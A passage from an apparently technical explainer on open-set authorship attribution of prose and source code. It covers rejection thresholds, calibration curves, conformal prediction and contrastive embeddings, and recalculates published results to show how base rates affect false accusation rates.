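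If Ana, a known author, wrote a document that the classifier attributes to Ben, and the verifier changes this to "unknown", Stolerman and colleagues count the result as correct. They reason, rightly, that "unknown" is better than a wrong name. However, the system can then be scored as correct on a known author's document without naming the author.

Treating F1 as accuracy gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. On the blogs, the classifier misnames 36% of known authors. A system that answered "unknown" to everything would score 100% on the outsiders and 36% on the known authors, or 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68 overall. This is more than twice the closed-set classifier's score of 0.32.

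Under a stricter rule that counts every "unknown" for a known author as a miss, even a perfect verifier could score no more than 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82 on the blogs. The reported 0.88 must therefore include some credit for these refusals. That credit is at most 0.18, so the strict score is between 0.70 and 0.82. The essay result is the better one to quote because the classifier misnames only about 7% of known authors there, so the credit is at most 0.04 and the reported 0.873 hardly depends on it.

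Other studies score rejections differently. Chen and colleagues count the rejection of the Henry James novel as an error, whereas Stolerman's rule would count it as a success, because a plain classifier would have wrongly attributed the novel to Dreiser. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which language model wrote a text, counts "unknown" as a miss whenever the system had samples from the true source.

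*Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution Task at PAN 2019* (Kestemont, Stamatatos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that also used the strict approach. The score was F1 averaged over the candidates alone, so rejecting an outsider's text avoided a wrong attribution but did not directly raise the score. The texts were fan fiction in four languages. Each problem had nine candidates with seven training texts each, and half of the test texts were by outsiders. The test texts came from a different fictional universe than the training texts, which made it harder to identify authors by their subject matter.

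A baseline that answered "unknown" when P1 − P2 was below 0.1 scored 0.545, and the best of the 12 entries scored 0.690. Removing 80% of the outsiders' texts, which raises p to 0.83, increased the two scores to 0.642 and 0.773. These scores are well below classify-verify's 0.87. The harder texts and the stricter marking both contribute to the gap, but the contest results aren't enough to tell how much each matters.

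Kestemont and colleagues also combined the entries, naming an author only when most of them picked the same one. This gave the highest precision in the contest, 0.748 against the winner's 0.716, but lower recall, 0.708 against 0.742. Nearly all the entrants added a rejection rule to a closed-set classifier, and none designed a classifier for unknown authors from the start.

### Imitated and disguised writing

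The essay corpus also contains texts in which the authors tried to fool a classifier, either by imitating another writer or by hiding their own style. Stolerman and colleagues ran classify-verify on these without training it on any such text, and with the threshold still tuned for ordinary essays at p = 0.5. All the authors were on the candidate list. The F1 scores were:

| Score used by the verifier | Imitation | Disguise |
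|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.367 | 0.809 |
| Gap-Conf | 0.826 | 0.784 |
| P1 | 0.612 | 0.874 |
| P1 − P2 | 0.693 | 0.874 |
| No verifier (closed-set classifier) | 0 | 0.044 |

The bottom row shows that the classifier almost never named the true author. Nearly all the credit in the other rows must therefore come from answering "unknown" instead of giving a wrong name. The method is useful because it protects people whom the classifier would have wrongly blamed, but it doesn't identify an author who has disguised their writing, so a blackmailer could still avoid detection.

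The choice of score matters more on deceptive text than on honest text. Gap-Conf was the best of the four scores against imitation and the worst against disguise. P1 − P2, the most reliable score on ordinary writing, failed to reject many of the imitations. Stolerman and colleagues cite an earlier detector that, unlike these methods, was trained on deceptive texts and scored 0.895 on imitation and 0.85 on disguise. An analyst who expects a particular kind of deception would do well to test for it.

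### Thirty programmers and a margin of one vote

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the simplest of these scores, P1, to source code, using the random forest and contest files from their closed-set experiments. To find a threshold, they first tested 30 programmers with nine files each. Nine of the 270 classifications were wrong, all with a confidence below 15%. One correct classification had a confidence of 13.7%. They concluded that the threshold should lie between 13.7% and 15%, and chose 15%, the stricter value.

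This step used misclassified files by known programmers in place of files by outsiders, on the assumption that the classifier's confidence would be about equally low for both.

They then tested the 15% threshold on new files. Of 150 files by the same 30 programmers, six fell below it. The forest had attributed four of these correctly and two incorrectly. They also tested 420 files by 30 programmers who were not in the training data. The highest confidence for any of these files was 14.7%, so the threshold rejected all 420. Across both tests, it rejected 422 wrong attributions and four correct ones.

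This is a very good result, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues set the threshold before they ran the test. But the forest has 300 trees, so 14.7% is 44 votes and 15% is 45, and one tree voting differently would have produced a false accusation.

The random way in which a forest grows makes differences of this size routine. If each tree has a 14.7% chance of voting for a given candidate, the standard error of the share over 300 trees is

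√(0.147 × 0.853 / 300) ≈ 0.020,

or about six votes. Growing the forest again from the same data could easily give the same file 50 votes, or 38. The highest of 420 scores probably had some luck behind it, so a second forest would more likely than not score this file lower, but it might push another file over the line. Using 3,000 trees would cut the standard error to about 0.65 percentage points, which is still twice the margin.

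More trees would not reduce the real overlap in vote counts between known and unknown authors. In the tuning round, one correct match had only 41 votes. A threshold low enough to accept a match like that would also have accepted the outsider with 44.

Thirty outsiders may also be too few to represent everyone else. If one programmer in ten wrote code that would cross the threshold, a random sample of 30 would still contain none of them about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The 420 rejections are therefore compatible with a false accusation rate that would trouble a court. The outsiders were also contestants in the same programming contest, so their code may not represent code written for other purposes, such as malware.

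Another analyst also cannot simply reuse the 15% threshold, which is specific to one forest and 30 candidates. With 30 candidates, the top share of the votes can be as low as 3.3%, so a 15% threshold can reject a match. With six candidates, the top share is never below 16.7%, so the same threshold would reject nothing. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues showed that a forest's votes carry information about whether the author is on the list. They say that the threshold has to come from the training data, and that an analyst can examine the rejected files by hand.

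### Testing a single suspect

The same paper reports a verification experiment with less favorable results. Suppose a teacher suspects that a programmer, Mallory, did not write the code she handed in. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a random forest on two classes, one containing Mallory's solutions to eight problems and the other containing solutions to the same problems by eight other people, who each contributed one. They tested the forest on six more files by Mallory and six by a programmer who was in neither class, and repeated the experiment with 80 different sets of people.

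The forest classified all of Mallory's files correctly. It assigned 82% of the stranger's 480 files to the mixed class and the other 18%, about 86 files, to Mallory.

Outsiders do much more damage here than in the other experiment, which caught every one, partly because this test has only two classes. With 30 candidates, the votes for a stranger's file scatter and no name gets many, whereas one of two classes always gets at least half. This test also had no rejection threshold, so a bare majority was enough to attribute the file to Mallory. And the mixed class represents "everybody else" poorly, since it consists of one file from each of eight people. A file by a stranger who is unlike all eight may be attributed to Mallory because there is no better option.

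A "not Mallory" result is therefore good evidence that someone else wrote the code, because none of Mallory's own files ended up in the mixed class. A "Mallory" result is weaker evidence. If there was an even chance beforehand that she wrote the file, the result raises it to 1 / (1 + 0.18), or 85%. If she was one of ten equally likely people, it raises the chance from 10% to about 38%, so someone else is still more likely to have written it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that a file classified as Mallory's is hers "with high probability", but their figures support this only if there was already good reason to suspect her.

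An analyst can require more than a bare majority before naming Mallory, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that the threshold can be adjusted to the number of false positives that is tolerable. Raising it would prevent some strangers' code from being attributed to Mallory, but would also reject some code that Mallory did write. When a student is accused of handing in someone else's work, wrongly rejecting the student's own code is the harmful mistake.

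## Setting the rejection threshold for source code

The 15% threshold that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found for 30 contest programmers applied to whole files of about 70 lines. In shared projects, one person's contribution to a file may be only a few scattered lines, so a threshold for such fragments must be based on separate measurements. *Git Blame Who?* reports these for C++ code from GitHub.

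*Git Blame Who?* has two versions with different figures. The thresholds below come from the earlier version, whose classifier attributed 73% of single fragments correctly among 106 programmers. In the 2019 version, which has 104 programmers, accuracy is about 50% averaged over fragments, or 60% averaged over authors. The earlier figures are therefore probably optimistic.

### Building a calibration curve

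A calibration curve shows how often a classifier is right at each level of confidence. To build one, an analyst does the following:

1. Train the classifier on part of the known authors' code and run it on the rest.
2. For each test sample, record the top vote share and whether the name was right.
3. Sort the samples into bins by vote share, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
4. Work out the accuracy in each bin.

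If vote shares were true probabilities, attributions in the 40–50% bin would be correct about 45% of the time. In *Git Blame Who?*, the random forest was correct far more often than its vote shares implied. Nearly 90% of attributions with a confidence of at least 40% were correct, as were nearly 95% of those with a confidence of at least 50%. Random forests are known to be underconfident in this way, because many trees vote for someone else even when the most popular name is correct. A second curve, for 15 programmers, had a similar shape, and the paper recommends a threshold of 40% or 50% based on both curves.

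Both curves come from known authors only, and this limits what they can show. Take one bin. Let b be the accuracy in it, k the share of known authors' samples that fall into it, and u the share of unknown authors' samples that do. With an in-set share of p,

share of names that are right = (p × k × b) / (p × k + (1 − p) × u).

The calibration data give b and k but not u, because they include no unknown authors, so the calibration curve is the same whatever u is. Suppose b is 95%, k is 10% and p is 0.5. If no sample by an unknown author scores high enough to reach this bin (u = 0), 95% of the names in it are right. The figure drops to 79% if 2% of their samples reach it, and to 47.5% if 10% do.

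Known authors' misclassified samples can score very differently from outsiders' samples, although Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed that one could stand in for the other when they chose their 15% threshold. In the first open-world test in *Git Blame Who?*, misclassified fragments by known authors reached a confidence of 75%, while no outsider's fragment passed 23%.

### Short fragments, copied code and long lists

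The fragments in *Git Blame Who?* come from git blame, a tool that credits each line of a file to the last person who changed it. The researchers treated each run of consecutive lines by one person as a sample and wrapped it in a dummy function so that a parser could build a syntax tree. In the 15-programmer collection, 54% of the samples were one line long and 17% were two. Each sample had 62,561 features, of which an average of about 90 were nonzero.

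Even a single line of code can help identify its author. A random forest trained and tested only on one-line fragments still reached about 65% accuracy among the 15 programmers, against roughly 70% for fragments of all lengths. But a threshold is hard to set because one person's fragments vary so much. Some are distinctive and others are lines that anybody could have written, so a known author's weakest matches overlap with an outsider's.

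The number of samples per author matters more than the length of each sample, up to a point. With 90 programmers, four samples each of at least 38 lines gave 54% accuracy, and ten samples of at least 18 lines gave 76%. Increasing to 150 samples of any length brought no further gain. A calibration curve requires additional samples that the classifier hasn't trained on, so both training and calibration are hard when an author has little code.

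Many authors have very little code. Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Pastrana and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving Code Stylometry Analysis in Underground Forums*, collected 90,085 snippets of C and C++ from 19,845 accounts on forums where people trade malware, game cheats and advice. The median account posted two snippets, and the median snippet was three lines long. In the contest data they used for comparison, the medians were six files per author and 68 lines per file.

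About 21% of the forum snippets were near-exact copies of others, and one appeared 109 times. Copying is a problem for any rejection threshold because if a candidate and an outsider have both posted the same borrowed function, the outsider's copy matches the candidate's training data almost perfectly. A stricter threshold will reject the candidate's weaker genuine matches long before it rejects that copy. Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues deleted samples that differed from another in less than 1% of their characters, which leaves copies with larger edits. This raised closed-world accuracy by only about a point, but that test measures confusion among candidates, not between candidates and outsiders.

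Finally, vote shares shrink as the candidate list grows. As a simple model, suppose that a share s of the trees recognise Ana's habits and vote for her, and that the rest spread their votes evenly over all n candidates. Her confidence is then

s + (1 − s) / n.

With s = 0.3, this gives 37% among ten candidates and about 31% among a hundred. With a threshold of 35%, the classifier would accept Ana in the first case and reject her in the second, although the evidence for her is the same. Real forests don't spread stray votes so evenly, and a new candidate who codes like Ana would take more than an even share of votes from her. Among the 106 programmers in *Git Blame Who?*, most fragments fell in the low-confidence bins, even though most bins were over 90% accurate.

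### Testing the curve with unknown programmers

The first open-world test in *Git Blame Who?* used the 15 programmers as candidates, with 250 fragments each, and took a small set of outsiders' fragments from the larger collection. Most of the outsiders' fragments scored below 20%, and the highest scored 23%. A threshold of 25% would have rejected them all, along with few correct attributions.

The next experiments did not confirm this, and the researchers call the first result "likely a quirk" of which suspects happened to be tested against which unknown authors. Some pairs of programmers are easier to tell apart than others. When the researchers trained a forest on two of the 15 at a time, its accuracy ranged from 77% to 97% depending on the pair.

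In the larger test, the researchers divided the 15 programmers into three groups of five. Each group served as the unknown authors for one round, while the other ten programmers formed the candidate set. Within each round, the researchers split the candidates' fragments into 11 parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the others. They included all the unknown authors' fragments in every test, so the totals contain 317,625 unknown samples and only 57,750 known ones.

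These totals count each fragment more than once. The 15 programmers had only 385 fragments each, or 5,775 altogether. This works out to 55 scorings of each fragment as an outsider's and ten as a known author's. With only 15 people in the sample, the percentages are less certain than the large totals make them look.

The researchers tested thresholds at ten-point intervals and calculated F1 for three aims: accepting correct attributions, rejecting fragments by unknown authors, and rejecting fragments that were by unknown authors or attributed to the wrong candidate. They also tested groups of seven fragments by the same person, to imitate an account with several contributions. The system averages each candidate's vote share across the seven fragments and chooses the candidate with the highest average.

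| | Single fragments | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known authors, without rejection | 68.3% | 98.0% |
| Best threshold for keeping correct names | 60% (F1 0.503) | 30% (F1 0.691) |
| Best threshold for rejecting unknown authors | 70% (F1 0.927) | 40% (F1 0.941) |

For single fragments, both thresholds are higher than the 40% or 50% that the known-author curves suggested, and about three times the 23% from the first test.

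Groups of fragments need a lower threshold because averaging reduces a candidate's share of the votes more when the match is wrong than when it is right. An outsider's first fragment might give Ana 60% of the votes because it contains a phrase she often uses. If the other six fragments resemble other candidates, Ana's average may be near 20%. When Ana wrote the fragments, she gets a fair share of the votes on each one, while the rest go to a different mix of people each time, so her average stays ahead. Averaging doesn't help against an outsider whose style is like Ana's throughout. It also requires that one person wrote all seven fragments, and a cautious contributor can prevent grouping by opening a new account for every change.

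### Correcting for the base rate

An F1 of 0.927 for finding unknown authors sounds excellent, but the mix of samples accounts for most of it. Unknown authors wrote 317,625 of the 375,375 samples, so p was only 0.154. Consider a system that answers "unknown" to everything. It finds every unknown sample, for a recall of 1, and its precision is 317,625 / 375,375 = 0.846. Its score is

F1 = 2 × 0.846 × 1 / (0.846 + 1) ≈ 0.917.

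The real system, with its 70% threshold, beat this useless one by 0.01.

The figures in *Git Blame Who?* also imply how many known authors' samples that threshold threw away. For finding unknown samples, the reported precision is 0.872 and the reported recall 0.989. So:

- unknown samples rejected: 0.989 × 317,625 ≈ 314,100
- all samples rejected: 314,100 / 0.872 ≈ 360,200
- known authors' samples rejected: 360,200 − 314,100 ≈ 46,100

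That is 80% of the 57,750 samples by known authors. The same calculation using the paper's figures for the third aim, rejecting anything unknown or wrongly named, gives 75%. Rounding is too small to explain the gap, so the loss was roughly 75 to 80%.

Similar arithmetic turns all four thresholds into rates that an analyst can use. These are calculations from the paper's precision and recall, and for the groups they assume the same mix of known and unknown authors:

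| Threshold | Known authors given the right name | Unknown authors given a candidate's name | Names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fragments, 60% | 29% | about 3% | 61% |
| Single fragments, 70% | 20–25% | 1% | 76–80% |
| Groups of seven, 30% | 78% | about 9% | 61% |
| Groups of seven, 40% | about 45% | 2% | about 77% |

The method's main achievement is the low false accusation rates in the third column. Yet at the 60% threshold, nearly four in ten of the names the classifier gives are wrong, because outsiders wrote so much of the test material that a false accusation rate of 3% produces about 10,800 false matches, against 16,900 correct ones.

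Only the last column would change with p. If every wrong name at the 60% threshold were given to an outsider's fragment, 31% of the names would be right at p = 0.05 and 90% at p = 0.5. The employer looking for the owner of an anonymous account should therefore take the rates in the two middle columns from a test like this one and combine them with an estimate of p for the case at hand.

F1 is a poor tool for choosing the threshold, because the threshold that maximizes F1 changes with p and because F1 ignores how much harm each kind of error does. *Git Blame Who?* says that the choice depends on the application and uses F1 only to suggest useful values. A more direct method is to decide what false accusation rate is tolerable, say 1%, and place the threshold just above the scores of 99% of the outsiders' samples. The analyst can then see how many correct attributions remain and judge whether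 the system is still worth running. At that threshold, between a fifth and a quarter of all single fragments here are still correctly attributed.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is a way of replacing raw vote shares with a score that has a statistical guarantee. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set it out in a book in 2005. It works with any classifier, and for authorship it can run as follows:

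1. Choose a measure of how badly a sample fits an author. With a random forest, this can be one minus the share of trees that vote for that author.
2. Hold back some samples by each known author and leave them out of training.
3. Score each of these calibration samples against the person who wrote it, to learn how badly an author's own work can fit.
4. Score the disputed sample against every candidate.
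5. For each candidate, count the calibration samples that fit as badly as the disputed one or worse, and turn the count into a p-value (no relation to the in-set share p).

If the candidate has m calibration samples,

p-value = (1 + number that fit as badly or worse) / (m + 1).

A low p-value for a candidate means that the disputed sample would be unusual for that author. The analyst chooses an error rate ε, and the method returns every candidate whose p-value is above it. The result may be one name, several names or none.

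Dmitri's file from the earlier invented example got 55% of the votes for Ana, 28% for Ben and 17% for Chloe. Suppose each candidate has 19 calibration files. Two of Ana's files got 55% or less of the votes for Ana, so her p-value is (1 + 2) / 20 = 0.15. None of Ben's files got 28% or less for Ben, and none of Chloe's got 17% or less for Chloe, so their p-values are each 1 / 20 = 0.05. With ε at 0.10, the method returns only Ana.

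The guarantee depends on exchangeability. A set of samples is exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change the probabilities, as with cards from a well-shuffled deck. If the disputed file is Ana's and is exchangeable with her 19 calibration files, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the 20 from best to worst fit. Its p-value is 0.10 or less only if it ranks among the worst two, which has a 10% chance of happening. The method will therefore wrongly exclude Ana from no more than 10% of her own files. This holds however her scores are distributed and even if the classifier is bad, although a bad classifier returns longer lists of names.

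Dmitri's file is not a draw from Ana's work, so the ranking argument doesn't apply to it. It could rank anywhere among her files, depending on how much he codes like her. The guarantee that the returned list contains the true author at least 90% of the time fails for him, because he is not among the candidates. If a fraction p of the files come from known authors, the guarantee across all files falls from 0.90 to p × 0.90. With p at 0.3, the true author is on the returned list between 27% and 30% of the time.

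Conformal prediction can still reject outsiders. With ε at 0.20, Ana's p-value of 0.15 is too low, so the method returns no candidates, meaning "unknown". However, it may also reject up to 20% of each candidate's own files. An analyst can set that limit in advance, which a raw vote threshold does not allow. The false accusation rate remains unknown until someone tests the system on outsiders.

Users of the method often summarise its output as credibility, which is the highest p-value (here 0.15), and confidence, which is one minus the second-highest (here 0.95). Only credibility is much use for detecting unknown authors. An unknown author whose code is unlike any candidate's might have a p-value of 0.05 for every candidate. Confidence would still be 0.95, because it only measures how badly the second-best candidate fits, but credibility would fall to 0.05.

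The guarantee can also fail for known authors. If Ana's calibration files come from one project and the disputed file comes from another with different coding conventions, the files are not exchangeable. Gong and Zhong (2026), in *How challenging it is to identify real code authors*, used 14,467 commits to five Apache projects and found that models lost 62% of their accuracy on average when applied to a different project. Accuracy also fell over time. Of the style measures they checked, only the share of variable names starting with a lowercase letter showed any stability across projects.

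The method can never rule out an author who has too few calibration files. The lowest possible p-value is 1 / (m + 1), where m is the number of calibration files for that author. With four files, the p-value can't fall below 0.2, so it never reaches a threshold of ε = 0.10. Pooling all the candidates' calibration files gives finer p-values, but the guarantee then holds only on average over the candidates. The method may wrongly reject far more than 10% of the files by a person with an erratic style.

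### Conformal thresholds on underground forums

Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the forum snippets. Their system removes copies and very short samples, splits each snippet into functions and classifies the functions with a random forest. It discards functions whose conformal confidence is below a threshold, and the rest vote on who posted the snippet. In closed-world tests, the whole procedure raised accuracy from 66% to 89% with 20 accounts and from 33% to 77% with 100. The improved figures cover only the material left after filtering, and the usual threshold of 50% rejected a third of the predictions.

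For the open-world test, 20 accounts were known and 80 unknown, so outsiders wrote about 80% of the samples. The study compares conformal confidence with plain vote shares:

| Score and threshold | Unknown authors' samples rejected | Known authors' samples rejected | Known authors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, 20% | 48% | 22% | – |
| Vote share, 40% | 94% | 62% | 6 of 20 |
| Conformal confidence, 90% | 93% | – | 15 of 20 |

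At nearly the same rate of rejecting outsiders, the conformal score retained 15 known accounts and the vote share only six. This is an advantage for an investigator who doesn't want to lose whole suspects from the analysis. But an account can be retained even when most of its samples are rejected, so the result is weaker than it looks. The number of known authors' samples that the conformal threshold kept would settle the matter, but the comparison counts only accounts. The vote-share test also seems to have skipped the other steps, such as splitting snippets into functions. If so, some of the gain came from those steps.

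The study's reported accuracies, 97% at the 40% vote threshold and 99% at the 90% conformal threshold, must leave out at least some of the outsiders' samples that were wrongly attributed to known authors. Out of every 100 samples, about 80 were by outsiders and 20 by known authors. The vote threshold let through about five of the 80 and eight of the 20, so at most 61% of the resulting attributions could have been correct. The conformal threshold let through between five and six of the 80. Even if it also let through all 20 samples by known authors and every one was attributed correctly, only 78% of the attributions would have been correct.

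The same researchers tried the system on the more realistic problem of finding people with accounts on two forums. They trained it on 21,359 functions from the largest forum and ran it on 9,736 functions from 2,515 accounts on the second largest. Most of those accounts presumably belonged to people with no account on the largest forum, but the number is unknown.

With a threshold of 85%, the system linked 16 pairs of accounts by two or more snippets. The researchers were confident of two of these pairs, in which the usernames were identical. In one, the system matched six of seven functions to the right account, and in the other, two of ten. The remaining 14 pairs had no such support. One account from the first forum appeared in six of the 16 pairs, and another, with only ten functions in the training data, appeared in five. A confidence above 85% did not show whether the second account's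 owner had several accounts on the other forum, other people had reposted its code, or its style was one to which the system tends to attribute other people's code.

The forum labels are also uncertain because they identify accounts rather than people. Several people may share an account, and a supposed outsider may be one of the 20 known users under another name. In that case, a correct match counts as a false accusation.

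### Files with several authors

Gong and Zhong note that most source files in real development have more than one author. Splitting such a file by author is easy when its edit history is public. Without the history, the analyst has to work out where one person's code stops and another's begins. *Supervised Authorship Segmentation of Open Source Code Projects* (Dauber, Erbacher and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem. It handles unknown authors differently from *Git Blame Who?*, an earlier paper also led by Edwin Dauber.

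The researchers gave the classifier an extra class, "someone else", alongside the contributors with known samples. For a project with n such contributors, the random forest chooses among n + 1 classes. It classifies every branch of the program's syntax tree, from single nodes up to whole files. The researchers needed the extra class partly because many projects had only one contributor with enough code elsewhere to train on, and a classifier can't learn from a single class. In a subset of 35 projects with plenty of training data, 25 had just two classes, one known person and everybody else, which made the task close to verification.

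With an extra class for "unknown", the forest can vote for that answer directly and doesn't need a threshold. But it has to learn the class from particular outsiders, the other people in the training projects, so the class has the same weakness as the mixed class in the test of Mallory's code.

The test was stricter than most because all the training code came from projects other than the one under examination. Dauber and colleagues point out that earlier work on shared code, including *Git Blame Who?*, allowed training and test samples from the same project. That may have made the earlier thresholds look more effective than they were, because a fragment can score highly by using the same library calls as its author's training samples, while an outsider from an unrelated project would score low for reasons other than style.

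Overall accuracy was 25% on the 53 projects that the researchers used for tuning and 30% on 29 others. Combining the predictions for neighbouring branches, with settings that varied by size, raised these figures to 47% and 42%. The basic method got 0.6% of the branches right in one tuning project and 99.7% in another.

This study's most awkward finding for setting a threshold is that accuracy barely changed as confidence rose, then fell at the highest confidence levels. A strict threshold would therefore have kept some of the worst answers. In *Git Blame Who?*, by contrast, accuracy rose with the number of votes.

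Dauber and colleagues suggest that high confidence was an unreliable sign of accuracy because many samples were tiny. About half were a single node at the end of a branch of the syntax tree, which might be one variable or one number. Such a sample has so few features that most decision trees in the forest apply the same tests and choose the same author, so the vote is nearly unanimous and confidence is high. For medium-sized branches, high confidence did go with somewhat better accuracy, but only over a limited range of sizes.

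Branch size was a better filter. With the combined method, accuracy on branches of seven nodes, or about one line of code, was 58% in the tuning projects and 38% in the others. At 35 nodes, or about five lines, it was 91% and 72%. An analyst can set a minimum size before looking at any votes, which seems a sensible first step for shared code. A test with unknown authors is still necessary, because their code can also meet the minimum size.

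## Comparing authors the system was never trained on

The leaves of a random forest are labelled with the candidates' names, so adding a suspect means training a new forest. An analyst can avoid this by using a system that learns to measure how similar two samples are. A neural network turns each sample into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and training adjusts the network so that samples by the same person get similar embeddings. The system compares two samples by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is one minus the cosine distance defined earlier and has a maximum of 1.

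The distance score in classify-verify also compares samples directly, but it uses raw letter counts. An embedding network learns which differences matter by training on writing from thousands of people, none of whom need to be suspects.

### Contrastive training, step by step

The usual way to train such a network is contrastive training. Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, applies it to prose as follows:

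1. Pick authors at random, and two texts by each. Together these form a batch.
2. Run every text in the batch through the network to get its embedding.
3. Take one text as the anchor. Compute its similarity to the other text by the same author (the positive) and to the texts by everyone else (the negatives).
4. Compute a loss, a number that is low when the anchor is much more similar to the positive than to any negative.
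5. Do the same for every text in the batch, adjust the network slightly to reduce the average loss, and start again with a new batch.

The loss for one anchor is

loss = −ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ)) ],

where s₊ is the similarity to the positive, s₋ is the similarity to each negative in turn, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose the anchor is one of Ana's files, τ is 0.1, and the batch holds one other file by each of the three programmers from the earlier example (the numbers are invented):

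| Anchor compared with | Similarity s | e^(s/0.1) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's other file | 0.6 | 403.4 | 0.727 |
| Ben's file | 0.5 | 148.4 | 0.268 |
| Chloe's file | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.005 |

The loss is −ln 0.727, or 0.318. Training pushes each wrong file away from the anchor in proportion to its share, so Ben's file gets a push about 55 times as strong as Chloe's. With a temperature of 1, Ben's push would be only 1.5 times as strong. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the people who are hardest to tell apart. If the similarities later reach 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, Ana's share rises to 0.992 and the loss falls to 0.008.

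Kirby points out that each batch is a small attribution problem with a new set of candidates. The network therefore gains little from memorising any one group of people, provided that the training data contain enough authors. Kirby's training data had 238,815 authors, and two rival methods that learn a reference point for each author did no better than chance on that many.

Kirby also compared contrastive training with the more obvious approach, a classifier that takes two texts together and labels them "same author" or "different authors". Both started from the language model BERT, and the contrastive version was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the classifier. The contrastive version could process twice as much of each text, but it was still more accurate when Kirby cut its input to the same length. The best model reached 98.4% on pairs of fan fiction stories whose authors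 and fictional worlds were both absent from training. It processed up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story. With 512 tokens and smaller batches, the figure was 92.6%.

A network can also lower its loss by learning who writes about what. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* addresses this problem in the Linux kernel. Because many developers work on the same part of the kernel for years, the researchers could restrict a batch to one part, such as networking, so that subject matter would not distinguish the authors. This limits the shortcut but doesn't eliminate it. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that training on many authors encourages a network to rely on style but doesn't guarantee that it relies on style alone.

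The kernel researchers trained a model on 3,131 developers and tested it on pairs of commits (saved changes to the code) by 672 others. The model's AUROC was 0.907 using the code alone, 0.931 using the commit message alone, and 0.932 using both. An earlier model, built for whole contest files and adapted to commits, reached only 0.675.

### One embedding, several tasks

Suppose an analyst has stored embeddings of files by Ana, Ben and Chloe and has set a similarity threshold of 0.70. An anonymous file by Dmitri has a similarity of 0.55 to the nearest of Ana's files, 0.41 to Ben's and 0.38 to Chloe's. For verification, the analyst compares the file with Ana's files only and concludes that she didn't write it. For open-set attribution, the system finds the nearest neighbour among all the stored files and returns "unknown" because its similarity is below 0.70.

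Later the analyst obtains three files that Dmitri is known to have written, runs them through the same network and stores the results. The next anonymous file has a similarity of 0.83 to one of them, and the system attributes the file to Dmitri without any retraining.

The similarities can all be low, unlike a forest's votes. An embedding can also capture a habit that only Dmitri has and that the forest did not use, if that habit helped to tell people apart in the training data.

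Álvarez-Fidalgo and Ortin (2025), in *Efficient Source Code Authorship Attribution Using Code Stylometry Embeddings*, tried this comparison with CLAVE, a network for Python code that they had trained contrastively on the work of 61,956 programmers. (OCEAN, by Mächtle and colleagues, uses the same approach for compiled programs.) CLAVE has an AUROC of 0.978 for verification. The test on new authors used 85 contestants from another Google contest, Kick Start, none of whom had appeared in CLAVE's training data. Each contestant had six known files and one test file.

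Álvarez-Fidalgo and Ortin compared two ways of naming the author: picking the nearest stored embedding, and training a support vector machine, a small classifier, on the 510 embeddings of known files. The classifier was right 92.3% of the time and made 45% fewer errors than the nearest-embedding method, which puts that method's accuracy at about 86%. Training took 156 milliseconds without a graphics processor, so the classifier can be retrained quickly for a new suspect. But it always names one of the authors it was trained on, even when someone else wrote the file. An analyst who uses it should therefore keep the raw similarity as a separate check on whether to accept the name.

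### Expert programmers the network had never seen

*Stylometry for real-world expert coders* is a harder test because it uses Python functions from well-regarded GitHub projects instead of contest solutions. The researchers collected 1,100 snippets from each of 104 programmers (114,400 in total) and used 80% of them for training. They also collected 110 snippets from each of 104 other programmers, whose code was not used in training. A typical snippet was about 300 characters long, and the programmers followed common coding standards, which leave less room for personal style.

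The researchers trained three networks. Two learned as ordinary classifiers to name one of the 104 training programmers, and the researchers then removed the final layer, the one that holds the names, and used the numbers beneath it as an embedding. (These two weigh the parts of a program differently, by methods called soft attention and self-attention.) The third network learned contrastively. In the test, each snippet got the name of whoever wrote the most similar other snippet in the test set:

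| Network | 5 seen authors | 5 unseen authors | 104 seen authors | 104 unseen authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, soft attention | 67.2% | 65.6% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| Classifier, self-attention | 69.1% | 71.4% | 31.6% | 36.9% |
| Contrastive | 62.0% | 51.4% | 35.5% | 22.9% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |

The self-attention network distinguished five programmers it had never seen about as well as five from its training data. Its accuracy was two points higher on the unseen programmers, but this difference isn't meaningful because accuracy varied by eight to ten points between random groups of five. With all 104, accuracy was five points higher on the unseen programmers, perhaps because they happen to be easier to tell apart.

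The contrastive network transferred worst, which is surprising given Kirby's results. The researchers suspect its vocabulary was the cause. It stored whole words from the training code and had no entry for a new variable name, whereas the other two could break an unfamiliar name into familiar pieces. The small number of training authors may also have hurt. With only 104 people, the same negative examples recur often, and a network can still learn to recognize those particular people.

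Dropping the list of names lowers accuracy for authors who were on it. The self-attention network identified the correct programmer among the 104 in its training set 44.8% of the time with its final layer in place, compared with 31.6% for nearest neighbours.

The "unseen" programmers in this study were still known authors in the sense used here, because each had 109 other snippets in the test set. A correct match was always available, and the system always gave a name. Some of those matches may have come from the same project as the snippet in question. The study shows that an embedding can transfer to new people, but not that the system would detect when the author is missing.

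### The threshold comes back

Contrastive training does not set the threshold, because the loss depends only on the differences between similarities. In the example with Ana's file, the similarities were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. If they were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the shares and the loss would be the same, but a threshold of 0.70 would now accept Ben's file as Ana's. Somebody has to set the threshold by measuring similarities between files from people who were not in the training data.

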